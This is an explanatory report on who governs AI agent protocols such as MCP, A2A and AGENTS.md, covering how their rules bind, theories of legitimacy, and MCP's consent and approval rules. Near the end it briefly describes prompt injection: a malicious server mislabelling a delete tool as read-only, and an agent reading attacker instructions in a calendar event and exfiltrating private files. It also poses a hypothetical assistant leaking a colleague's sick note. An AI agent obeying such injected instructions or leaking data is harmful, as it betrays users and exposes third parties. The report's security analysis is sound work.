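# Who Sets the Rules for AI Agents: The Governance of MCP, A2A and Other Agent Protocols

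## What agent protocols are and how their rules shape conduct

An agent protocol is a published set of rules for how AI agents exchange messages with tools, users or one another. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions to complete a task, such as searching a company's files, editing code or sending an email. The two most important protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and hand it work. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund launched in December 2025 by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects.

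These documents mostly specify how systems connect and exchange data, but they also include rules about behaviour, such as when a person should approve an action, how much one agent must reveal to another, and whose instructions prevail when two sets conflict. No law requires anyone to follow these rules, but much of the industry builds on them, so it matters who writes them and with what authority.

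### One request, two protocols

A language model on its own only produces text. It can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to carry them out one by one, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent can carry out such steps itself by calling tools, which are functions that read, analyse or change something outside the agent.

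MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot or a code editor. Each client is a connector inside the host that links it to a single server. The server is the service that offers the tools. Servers can also supply data and ready-made prompt templates (*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, 2025), but the questions about conduct arise with tools.

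Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a free evening next week and book a table for four. The user's calendar has an MCP server, and a restaurant-booking company runs its own agent.

1. The client asks the calendar server what it offers, using a message named "tools/list". The server returns the names of its tools with plain-language descriptions, and the host places these in the model's context.
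2. The model picks a tool that looks up free time. The client sends a "tools/call" message with the tool's name and the dates to check.
3. The server runs the function and returns the result: Tuesday and Thursday are free.
4. If the server needs something from the user along the way, such as which of two calendars to check, it replies that it requires input and lists its questions. The client then sends the original call again with the answers attached.
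5. For the table, the assistant turns to A2A. It reads the booking agent's "agent card", a structured description of what that agent can do and how to reach it.
6. The assistant delegates the task. The booking agent works on it, perhaps for some time, sends progress updates and returns a confirmation. It need not disclose its plans, prompts or tools.
7. The assistant reports back to the user.

The booking agent may well use MCP in turn to reach the restaurant's reservation system. For this reason, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two protocols as layers, with MCP covering how an agent calls a capability and A2A covering how one agent asks another to do work.

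### Format rules and conduct rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification uses capitalised keywords to show how binding a rule is, a convention it takes from internet standards. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation from which an implementer may depart with good reason, and MAY marks an option. The words have these meanings "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". The specification's main principles on user consent use them in lower case, where they have only their ordinary English meaning.

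The specification's tools page, which the Model Context Protocol project (2026) published in July, contains both format rules and conduct rules. Format rules concern what a message looks like. One of them is that every request MUST include certain fields, among them the client's identity. Conduct rules cover what an agent or the software running it should do, beyond how messages are formatted. For example, there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. An application could drop this approval step and its messages would still be well formed.

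Rules about format and rules about conduct overlap, because a format can make careful conduct easier or harder without mentioning it. The reply in step 4, which a server uses to ask for input, is part of the format, but it also gives every server a standard way to check with a person before acting. In Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026), the head of product at the database company Supabase plans to use it to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data. Supabase had wanted to do this for a while, but the older message format did not suit its servers.

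### Whom a coding agent obeys

The clearest small example of a conduct rule comes from a third AAIF project, AGENTS.md, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Software projects keep this plain text file among their code to tell coding agents how to build the program, which tests to run and which files to leave alone. The format has no required fields. Large projects keep several of these files in different folders (OpenAI's main code repository had 88 at one count), so their instructions can conflict with one another. They can also conflict with what the user types.

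The FAQ on the official AGENTS.md page states which instructions take precedence when they conflict: "The closest AGENTS.md to the edited file wins ..."

That line ranks three parties: the person typing comes first, then the team that maintains the folder, then the people who set policy for the whole project. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of Gutenberg, the WordPress editor, whose file forbids lower layers of the code to depend on higher ones. Under the rule, if a contributor explicitly tells the agent to ignore the layering, the agent should do so.

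AGENTS.md makes the user the final authority in an FAQ answer, without a capitalised keyword, but it could have ranked instructions differently. An employer might reasonably want company policy to outrank an employee's prompt, and the code editor Cursor ranks its own rules that way. The software vendor Unblocked quotes Cursor's documentation as putting team rules first, project rules second and user rules last. Cursor was also among the companies that helped develop AGENTS.md.

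Whether agents actually behave this way depends on the software that reads the files. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, joins the files together from the top of the project downwards, and according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* the closer files prevail because they appear later in the combined prompt. Precedence here is a matter of position in a text, with the model left to act on it. Two details pull Codex away from the official line:

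- Codex looks for files between the project's top folder and the folder where the user launched it. A user who launches it at the top and asks for a change in the payments folder gets the top-level file, although the payments file is closer to the edited code.
- Codex stops adding files once the total reaches a size limit, 32 KiB by default. Since it starts from the top, the files that should win are the first to go, and Unblocked adds that the user sees no warning in the session.

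Kearns therefore advises projects with nested files to test the agents they rely on. Some evidence suggests that once an agent has read such files, their content affects its conduct. Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues, whose study Kearns summarises, evaluated four coding agents and found that they generally followed specific instructions in the files, although the files did not significantly improve the agents' success at their tasks.

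### How a voluntary specification comes to bind

Nobody has to use MCP, and those who do can deviate from it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares agent protocols with internet protocols, argues that such standards succeed through "soft power and network effects" rather than through a mandate. The consequences of deviating are much more serious for some rules than for others.

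Message formats are a protocol's most binding rules, because two programs that use different formats cannot work together. The July 2026 release of MCP removed the opening handshake between client and server. It also required web requests to carry headers naming the method and the tool, so that a company's gateway can route or block a call without reading the body of the request. Developers whose code relied on the old session identifiers have to change it. The maintainers now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, which gives developers time to adapt, but the maintainers still set the schedule.

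The normative text, meaning the sentences with keywords such as SHOULD, affects only people who read it. A security reviewer or a corporate customer can cite a SHOULD about human approval, but the software still works if the developer ignores it.

Many developers never study the specification closely, because they build on a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that implements the protocol. The maintainers updated the SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# on the day of the July release. Programs built on an SDK tend to keep its default behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues observe that servers inherit the logic of the official SDKs, including logic that security researchers have criticised. An SDK's defaults therefore have a strong influence on conduct, arguably stronger than that of a sentence in the specification.

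Conformance tests keep the SDKs in line with the text. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, an SDK must pass every applicable required test for Tier 1 and 80% of them for Tier 2, and it can lose its tier if tests fail continuously for four weeks. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* records that an audit in August 2026 left the official PHP SDK in Tier 3. It passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, almost entirely because of authorisation failures.

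A rule known as SEP-2484 (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, the document through which contributors change MCP) now requires a test before most technical changes become final, but the Model Context Protocol project limited it to behaviour that another program can observe, chiefly in the messages themselves. A failed check on a MUST counts as a failure, one on a SHOULD produces a warning, and a MAY needs no check. The tests don't cover requirements about what an application displays to its user. They therefore don't enforce the requirement for a human in the loop, which is only a SHOULD and is met on a screen. MCP's strongest means of holding implementers to its rules thus applies to format and mostly not to conduct.

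Registries and directories can fill part of that gap. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has a directory of connectors that listed over 950 MCP servers in July 2026 and that millions of people use every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Developers submit their servers for inclusion, and the operator of such a directory can require things that the specification only recommends or doesn't mention. This private power is separate from authority over the specification's text, though the two have been closely linked at Anthropic.

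Customers and large platforms also lead developers to adopt a protocol. OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, began to support MCP across its products in March 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that the Chinese phone maker Huawei has standardised on A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps. An app developer who wants Celia to delegate tasks to an app's agent then has little reason to debate the merits of A2A. Because the foundation has an interest in telling success stories, decisions by rivals to build on the same protocol are better evidence than the enthusiastic quotations from executives in its announcements.

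### Network effects and the scale of adoption

MCP has a network effect, meaning that it becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it. If 20 assistants each need to work with 1,000 tools and every pair requires its own connector, developers have to write 20,000 connectors. *From Glue-Code to Protocols* (2025) calls this the "MxN" integration problem. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each tool implements it once, so developers need only 1,020 implementations. Each new server then makes MCP more attractive to the makers of assistants, and each new assistant makes it more attractive to those who build servers.

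The same effect gives influence to whoever controls the specification. A developer who dislikes a rule can copy the specification and change it, but no servers or assistants will support the copy at first. Such a specification is a de facto standard, binding because nearly everyone uses it. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the people who define it hold significant power over the ecosystem "without any formalised authority".

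At its launch in December 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers. Bucknall and colleagues cite over 70,000 "potential" servers by February 2026, and add that the internet took roughly two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. Their figure comes from Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, and counts candidates before verification. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 73,338 candidates, mainly from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates and GitHub entries that no user had starred, used a language model to filter out documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 verified servers, about a quarter of the original number, offering 177,436 tools.

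The verified count is the better one to quote for public servers. It is probably too low for all servers, since it omits those that companies run privately and genuine ones with poor documentation. MCP has spread very fast by either count, but the comparison with internet hosts uses the unfiltered one.

Stein's data cover about 78 million downloads of server packages. The share that went to "action" tools, which change something in the outside world, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software-related tools made up 90% of downloads. Stein warns that the data count installations, not calls, and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The shift toward action tools still matters for conduct rules, because a missing approval step does less harm when an agent can only read.

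The figures for A2A count supporters and contributors instead, which is weaker evidence of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *Agent2Agent (A2A)*, showed 1,289 contributors in November 2026.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified public MCP servers | 19,388 | February 2026 | Stein |
| Monthly downloads of the Tier 1 MCP SDKs | close to 500 million | July 2026 | Model Context Protocol |
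| Organisations backing A2A | over 150 | August 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Organisations contributing to A2A | 262 | November 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Open-source projects using AGENTS.md | over 60,000 | December 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation |

Anthropic put monthly SDK downloads at over 400 million in the same month, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of developers, since one developer can install the same package many times, but a fourfold rise within months is hard to explain without real growth.

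### Three kinds of standard-setter

Bucknall and colleagues borrow a classification from Brad Biddle's 2016 work on computing industry standards. A single company may develop and promote a specification, as Anthropic did with MCP. A consortium, such as AAIF, is an industry-led group without government recognition. Eight companies hold AAIF's most influential memberships. Formal standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) draw their authority from national delegations or treaty.

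The labels are a weaker guide to openness than one might expect. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's core protocols, is also a consortium under this scheme, although it has no members and anyone interested can take part. When a company hands its protocol to a consortium, the category changes at once, but how much else changes depends on that consortium's rules.

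MCP and A2A both made that move within about two years of MCP's release:

- **November 2024:** Anthropic releases MCP.
- **March 2025:** OpenAI begins to support MCP. IBM releases its Agent Communication Protocol, a way for agents to talk to one another.
- **April 2025:** Google launches A2A, which it later donates to the Linux Foundation.
- **August 2025:** IBM's protocol merges into A2A. OpenAI releases AGENTS.md.
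- **9 December 2025:** The Linux Foundation announces AAIF, with MCP, AGENTS.md and Block's agent framework goose as its first projects.
- **January and February 2026:** MCP's conformance tests become available on 23 January and the SDK rankings follow on 23 February, by the dates in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System*. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announces an AI Agent Standards Initiative.
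- **March 2026:** A2A reaches version 1.0, its first stable specification.
- **28 July 2026:** The MCP maintainers publish the revision that drops the handshake.
- **17 August 2026:** A2A joins AAIF, which brings both protocols under the same foundation.

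## What would make a standards body a legitimate authority

Political theorists use the word "legitimacy" to mean either that people accept an authority or that the authority is rightful. Developers who build on MCP and A2A accept the authority of the protocols' maintainers in practice, whether or not the maintainers have a right to it. Two people arguing about a standards body's legitimacy can easily talk past each other if they are using different senses of the word.

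*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. The paper's definition of ruling includes issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience, so a body without courts or police can rule. MCP's maintainers do this on a small scale when they rank SDKs by their test results.

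Adoption figures and endorsements are evidence only of acceptance within a particular group. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what legitimacy requires depends on the interaction between the communities that must accept an institution's authority and the norms of the wider society. For an agent protocol, those communities are mainly developers and their employers. They may fully support the protocol while most of the people whose messages or money an agent handles have never heard of it.

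If a body has the right to rule, people have what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to follow its rules, one that holds even when they think a particular rule is poor. A club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason. Critics should also try to reform a legitimate body before rejecting it. Legitimacy is a lower bar than justice, since people disagree about what justice requires and would have few institutions left if they supported only perfect ones.

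Some rules raise no question of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the rule of the road, where everyone needs to drive on the same side and people have little reason to disagree about which side. The name of MCP's "tools/list" message is a similar case. But even people who want a rule about when a person must approve an agent's action will disagree about its content, depending on how much they value speed or fear mistakes. Conduct rules therefore need a legitimate author more than most format rules do.

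### Input, output and throughput

The most common vocabulary for judging the right to rule comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. His *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, meaning that binding decisions should originate in the authentic preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, meaning that decisions should serve the common interest by solving problems that people cannot solve individually, through the market, or through voluntary cooperation.

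For Scharpf, output legitimacy also includes safeguards that stop rulers from using their powers for the special interests of "office holders and their clienteles". This matters a good deal for a vendor consortium, because its protocol might work very well and still steer business towards the companies that wrote it.

The two kinds of legitimacy can conflict. Decisions by consensus have high input legitimacy, but when interests diverge, the search for agreement may prevent any effective solution. Majority voting is faster, but the outvoted minority needs a reason to trust the majority, and Scharpf thinks this trust depends on a shared identity. Competing AI companies, their customers and the strangers whose data their agents handle have little shared identity, so giving everybody a vote would not be enough to make a protocol's rules legitimate.

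Scharpf's terms don't cover the process that turns preferences into decisions. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), calls the quality of this process throughput legitimacy. It depends on how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. For a protocol, the right to vote on a change is part of input legitimacy. Whether the maintainers explain why they rejected an objection affects throughput legitimacy, and whether the new rule stops agents from deleting files by mistake affects output legitimacy.

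Schmidt finds that good results (output) can make up for weak participation (input), and wide participation for poor results, but the public is unlikely to forgive a lack of either because the procedure (throughput) was excellent. A biased or corrupt procedure, however, discredits even good results and wide participation. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, therefore describes throughput as indispensable but no substitute for input or output. In later work, Scharpf also limits how far input and output can compensate for each other. A government that fails to solve problems may destroy the possibility of input legitimacy, as in the Weimar Republic, and an authority without input legitimacy may in time lose its effectiveness.

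Bucknall and colleagues have applied these three terms to MCP. They find that letting anyone contribute helps its input, but that the limited means of holding its leaders to account offset the benefit of working in public. They do not judge its output.

All three concepts come from the theory of democratic states and fit protocols imperfectly. Scharpf observes that associations without a territory, such as professional bodies and clubs, have little power over their members unless they can rely on the state's laws. A de facto standard is an awkward case for this view because compliance is legally voluntary, as in a club, but a developer who refuses may lose access to most of the market.

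### A standard short of global democracy

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund, whose design and major actions require the consent of states. They reject three simple tests for such bodies:

- **Consent of states.** Many states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on.
- **Consent of democratic states.** A weak state often cannot afford to refuse, and democratic governments tend to neglect the interests of foreigners.
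- **Global democracy.** There is no worldwide political community or structure through which everyone could have an equal say.

They still treat the ongoing consent of democratic states as a presumptive requirement. No state has given such consent to a consortium like the Agentic AI Foundation, so their standard applies to it only by analogy. The other requirements are easier to apply. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, once the burden of switching is counted. It must also have integrity, meaning no glaring gap between what it professes and what it does. Integrity is a useful test for any foundation that advertises itself as neutral, because anyone can compare that claim with its charter.

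Buchanan and Keohane treat these three criteria as factors that add up, so an institution that is weak on one may still have a fair claim to legitimacy. But outsiders often lack the information to apply the criteria, and people disagree about what fairness demands. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require that outsiders be able to find out what the institution does and challenge the terms on which it is held accountable.

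Accountability, in their account, has three elements: standards to meet, information about performance, and someone able to impose a penalty. An institution can have all three and still answer to the wrong people. They cite the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A consortium whose board answers to the companies that pay for its seats would have the same problem.

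Publishing everything is not enough, because the information must also be affordable to obtain, someone must interpret it, and it must reach people with a motive to use it. An open-source project may hold every debate in public, and a consumer group with no engineers may still be unable to follow it. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their more controversial policies publicly and in time for critics to respond. They suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedure, in which a government agency invites comments on a draft rule before adopting it. If an institution persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it, they would presume it is illegitimate, much as a buyer would distrust a seller who refuses to let a mechanic inspect a used car.

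### The WTO's six principles

Trade law contains a more specific test for standards bodies. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to use international standards as a basis for regulation, although, as Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, explain, it leaves them some flexibility over which standard they choose and how they use it. Governments therefore need to know which standards count as international. According to International Trade Centre's *International standards*, the responsible WTO committee agreed on six principles in 2000 and reconfirmed them in 2009:

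1. **Transparency:** interested parties can see what is under development and have time to comment.
2. **Openness:** relevant bodies from all WTO members can take part without discrimination.
3. **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
4. **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards meet real regulatory and market needs without distorting competition.
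5. **Coherence:** standards bodies avoid duplicating one another's work.
6. **Development dimension:** developing countries have a realistic chance to participate.

Most of the principles concern input and throughput, while the fourth concerns output. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* describes ISO and IEC procedures as a means of safeguarding these principles. The principles matter because a company's rule that later passes through a qualifying body can become a basis for regulation in many countries.

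The list has gaps as a general test of legitimacy. It doesn't cover how leaders can be removed, and it defines openness by country, so a body could satisfy it without hearing from anyone its rules affect. The impartiality principle is probably the hardest for a vendor consortium to meet.

### Consent through adoption

Perhaps the simplest defence of a private standards body is that nobody has to use its standards. Mark Nottingham (2023), a longtime participant in internet standards work, argues that a standards body cannot impose its will because its product "has to be proven by market adoption". On this view, wide adoption is some evidence of cooperation, and a standard gains legitimacy as it becomes binding. The argument is persuasive for early adopters of MCP such as OpenAI, which had the engineers and customers to promote its own protocol but chose a competitor's.

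The main objection is that consent counts only if it is voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane require "substantial" voluntariness, and they doubt that a weak state's decision to join the WTO qualifies, given how much it would lose by staying out. A small software company faces a similar choice. It can leave MCP for a fork, a modified copy with rules it likes better, but the fork will connect it to far fewer servers.

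An example with invented values shows how large that obstacle can be. Suppose each server a user can reach is worth one unit to that user. The original network has 70,000 servers, roughly the unfiltered count for MCP. The fork has 500 servers and a better rule, which is worth *r* units to the user. Staying is worth 70,000 units and leaving is worth 500 + *r*, so the user gains by leaving only if *r* is greater than 69,500, which is 139 times the value of all the fork's servers combined.

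| Servers on the original | Servers on the fork | Leaving pays if the rule is worth more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 500 | 100 |
| 19,388 (the verified count for MCP) | 500 | 18,888 |
| 70,000 | 500 | 69,500 |
| 70,000 | 70,000 (everyone moves together) | 0 |

If a user stays on the largest network, we can infer only that the better rule is worth less than 69,500 units to them. They might be happy with the existing rule, or they might consider it 50,000 units worse than the alternative. Staying is therefore very weak evidence that users approve of any particular rule, though it is good evidence that the network is valuable.

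The threshold also rises as the original network grows. When the original had 600 servers, a user who stayed revealed much more about their opinion of the rules. This suggests that Nottingham's argument is strongest for a young standard and weakens as the standard becomes binding. The last row of the table also shows that even a slightly better rule would justify moving if all servers moved at once, but no single user gains by going first.

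The illustration exaggerates in some respects. Few users need 70,000 servers. If a user needs 20 and the fork has 15 of them, the rule only has to be worth more to that user than the missing 5. An application can also support both protocols, which takes extra engineering but loses no connections. Some conduct rules don't require a fork at all, since an application's maker can demand stricter human approval than MCP recommends.

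Internet history suggests that established protocols are hard to replace. IPv6, the successor to the internet's main addressing protocol, became a standard in 1998. Bucknall and colleagues report that it still serves only around half of internet users, because it is not backwards compatible and early adopters bore significant costs. They consider direct competition with MCP likely infeasible. Many of the companies that could finance an alternative already support MCP through the Agentic AI Foundation.

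A defender of consent could argue that the largest companies can solve the coordination problem. If the makers of a few leading assistants left together, many servers would follow. The maintainers know this, so the threat probably restrains them. But it protects the companies that can make it, which already have the most influence over the protocol. It does little for a small developer who objects to a rule those companies like.

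### Authority earned through good results

Competence may establish a right to rule even if adoption doesn't. The people who build a protocol know which designs fail in use, and they can test a proposal by implementing it. The strongest historical support for this position is the contest between TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs, and Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival developed through formal international bodies. The European Community and large vendors endorsed OSI, but its committees had to reconcile so many interests that the specifications became too complex to implement easily. By the early 1990s, many of those committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

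Expert control may be especially useful for security. Bucknall and colleagues criticize the concentration of power around MCP, but they concede that it might help security or even be necessary for it, since a small leadership could put security features ahead of other demands.

Technical skill is enough to answer only some of the questions that a conduct rule raises. An engineer can measure how often an approval prompt interrupts a user and how many errors it catches, but how much inconvenience a user should accept to protect somebody else is a moral judgement. Engineers have no special authority to make that judgement, and they may not notice that they are making it. Cath Speth (2021) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) through three years of fieldwork, archival research and 65 interviews. Cath Speth found that its technologists mainly intervened in matters of public interest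 when their own, culturally particular political commitments were under threat, a stance the study calls "engineered innocence".

That evidence comes from one organisation with an unusual culture, and MCP's maintainers may behave differently. But the general concern dates back to at least 1974, when a US congressional subcommittee warned that standardisation by committee tends, by its structure, to exclude relevant interests (cited in Iversen, 2004).

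Supporters of expert authority could answer that experts can consult others and that anyone can check their results. Independent researchers can examine a protocol's security record, for example. This answer has merit, but it means that experts keep their authority only while outsiders can obtain the evidence and have some say in what counts as a good result.

### People who never adopted anything

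Suppose an employee's AI assistant reads a mailbox through an MCP server and includes details from a colleague's sick note in a reply to a supplier. The employee chose the assistant and perhaps clicked a button to approve the message, but the colleague had no say in either decision.

Consent cannot justify the rules to this colleague. Scharpf traces the moral force of consent to a Roman-law maxim, *volenti non fit iniuria*, which holds that people who agree to something cannot complain if it harms them. The employee's agreement doesn't waive the colleague's right to complain. Rules on human approval have the same gap, because the person who approves an action may not be the person it harms.

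Scharpf describes the problem between countries as a loss of congruence between those who govern and those who live with the results. When Germany's central bank set interest rates, its decision could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for it. Agents also affect people who had no say, on a small scale, whenever they send a message, cancel a booking or disclose a record. Similarly, Bucknall and colleagues argue that the freedom to fork a project and start a rival addresses only contributors' concerns, although people who contribute nothing can also have a valid interest in how a protocol is governed.

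One answer is that everyone affected by a rule should have a voice in making it. The strongest argument for this is that outsiders' interests count as much as users' and that outsiders know about harms developers may never see. The usual objection is that nobody could list all the people affected by a protocol that millions use, let alone organise a vote among them, and that an open invitation to comment tends to attract those with the money and time to respond.

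But people affected by a protocol can have a voice in its governance without having a vote. Buchanan and Keohane rely on outside researchers, journalists and campaign groups to collect and interpret information about an institution and put pressure on it, so not everyone affected has to take part in evaluating it. A protocol body could make this easier by requiring proposers to state the likely effects of each proposal on third parties, or by reserving some seats for privacy and consumer organisations. This only works if such groups exist and take an interest. Buchanan and Keohane drew on human rights and environmental policy, where independent organisations are plentiful, but a dispute over the text of a tool-calling specification is less likely to attract them.

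MCP's maintainers owe the colleague in the example a good reason for exposing that person to the risk, and a way to contest that reason. The colleague has no duty to obey the maintainers. Compensation for the harm has to come from ordinary law.

### Public interest and public bodies

The last position is that only public bodies may settle matters of public interest. It builds on the work of Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance. *Open Standards and Global Politics* (DeNardis, 2009) describes standards as a form of technological rulemaking, with implications for public safety, national security, individual privacy, political expression and other areas. *Protocol Politics*, DeNardis's book from the same year, argues that protocols are political as well as technical, according to a summary by Internet Governance Lab (2019). If the people who set standards are also deciding questions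 of public interest, it matters a great deal who they are and how they decide.

Engineers disagree about whether protocols are political. A draft by ten Oever for an internet research group sets out the competing views and notes that the early internet community already knew it had to make decisions on political issues. In agent protocols, rules about conduct are easy to classify as political. Whether an agent must ask before it passes on personal data is plainly a question about privacy, regardless of whether message formats are political.

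DeNardis's argument shows that it matters who makes the rules, but not that the rule-maker must be public. The best argument for a public rule-maker is that legislatures answer to voters, courts can review their decisions, and the law can protect people who never agreed to anything, while a consortium of companies offers outsiders none of these safeguards.

Yet a public body may be slow, as the OSI effort was, and it may not be very democratic. In an international organisation, some national delegations come from governments that do not represent their people, and democratic governments tend to overlook foreigners. A decision moved from a consortium to a treaty organisation could therefore still lack a clear mandate.

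A division of labour would avoid some of these problems. Public authorities could set the outcomes, such as a duty to obtain consent before disclosing health data, and leave the design of messages to engineers. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's main protocol, is a partial precedent. The US government did not write it, but required all federal websites to support it by the end of 2016. Bucknall and colleagues count this requirement, along with free certificates and browser warnings, among the changes that finally made HTTPS widespread. Such a division of labour seems the most convincing version of the case for a public body. Until a law arrives, however, a protocol's maintainers still decide questions of public interest because nobody else has done so.

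### Five questions for judging a protocol body

*‘Lowering your standards’?* (Mason, 2019) has already examined a standards body in this way, assessing the procedural legitimacy of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. Each of the four positions identifies something a legitimate protocol body should have, and the questions below are ways to check for it. A body can do badly on one question and still have a reasonable claim to authority, especially if the alternatives are worse. Following Schmidt, though, serious bias in the process should count heavily against a body even when the results look good.

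1. **Who may take part, and who may vote?** The right to comment is worth much less than the right to decide. It also matters whether a vote comes from contributing work, from paying a fee or from representing people whom the rules affect.
2. **Can anyone remove the leaders?** Without some penalty, accountability amounts to publishing information. If removal is possible, the next thing to check is whether the people with that power are independent of the leaders and their employers.
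3. **Does the body record its reasons and the objections to them?** An outsider should be able to find out why the body adopted a rule, what critics said and how the decision-makers answered.
4. **Can those who disagree afford to leave?** The answer depends on how many of the connections they need would survive, and on whether they could adopt a better rule without leaving at all.
5. **Do the results serve the people they affect, including outsiders?** Useful evidence includes security failures, who paid for them, and whether the rules protect anyone besides the user and the vendor.

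## MCP's rules on user consent and human approval

MCP's central conduct rules cover when an application must ask a person before sharing data or taking an action. The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification lists principles under which users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations, and hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Hosts must also get consent before exposing a user's data to a server.

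All of this is in lower case and so has no formal force. The list is followed by an admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The first capitalised keyword comes next, a SHOULD recommending that developers build robust consent flows, document security implications and add access controls.

The specification's page on tools is more concrete. Besides the SHOULD about a human in the loop, it recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when one runs, and present confirmation prompts "for operations". Security advice further down the page recommends showing users a tool's inputs so that they can notice data leaking out, but it recommends prompts only for "sensitive operations", which it does not define. The page therefore supports both confirming every call and confirming only the risky ones.

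Researchers have read these passages in opposite ways. According to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026), user consent is mandatory under MCP. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) says the standard specifies no approval mechanism. Both overstate the case, because the specification recommends approval but does not require it.

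The rules on web headers are much firmer than those on human approval. A server can ask the client to copy one of a tool's parameters into a header. The tools page sets six constraints on that header's name and use, each with a MUST or a MUST NOT. For example, the name can't be empty or contain a line break. A client that connects over the web MUST drop any tool that violates these constraints. It therefore has to reject a delete tool whose header name contains a line break, but if its developer has a good reason, it may run a valid delete tool without asking anyone.

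MCP's rules on what a host should do for its user during a tool call are mostly recommendations. The tools page sets firmer requirements for servers, which MUST validate inputs and limit how often clients call their tools. The header rules are also strict, for sound technical reasons, since a malformed header can cause problems for every machine between the client and the server.

### Labels on tools

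A server can attach labels called annotations to a tool to describe its behaviour. Four of these are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. A host can use them to decide when to interrupt the user. For example, it might skip the approval prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, describes how Codex bases approval decisions on these hints.

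A malicious server can annotate its delete tool as read-only. Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts the original debate over annotations in a March post. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. Under the compromise they reached, every annotation is a hint, clients MUST treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

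The host also decides which servers to trust, which weakens this MUST. The maintainers report that most clients treat a server as trusted once the user decides to install it. If a server provides no annotations, the client should default to the cautious assumption that its tools are destructive and reach outside systems. But many servers provide none, and clients vary in how strictly they apply this default.

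Even accurate labels can't show a user what happens when tools work together. The software developer Simon Willison has described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three might read an attacker's instructions in a calendar event, collect private files and send them out. A user who approves each tool separately may see nothing alarming in any single request.

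By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features, including one written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI. The maintainers were also forming an interest group, whose published agenda includes how annotations should interact with human-in-the-loop requirements. They named Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, "among others", as participants. These companies build both hosts and servers, so they know the problem well, and they also have a commercial interest in how often an agent has to stop and ask for approval.

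### What a server may ask a user

MCP's firmest rules about users cover elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for information during a task. In form mode, the client displays a short form and passes the answers back to the server. In URL mode, the user opens a web page and interacts with the server or another service there, so what the user types never reaches the client or the model.

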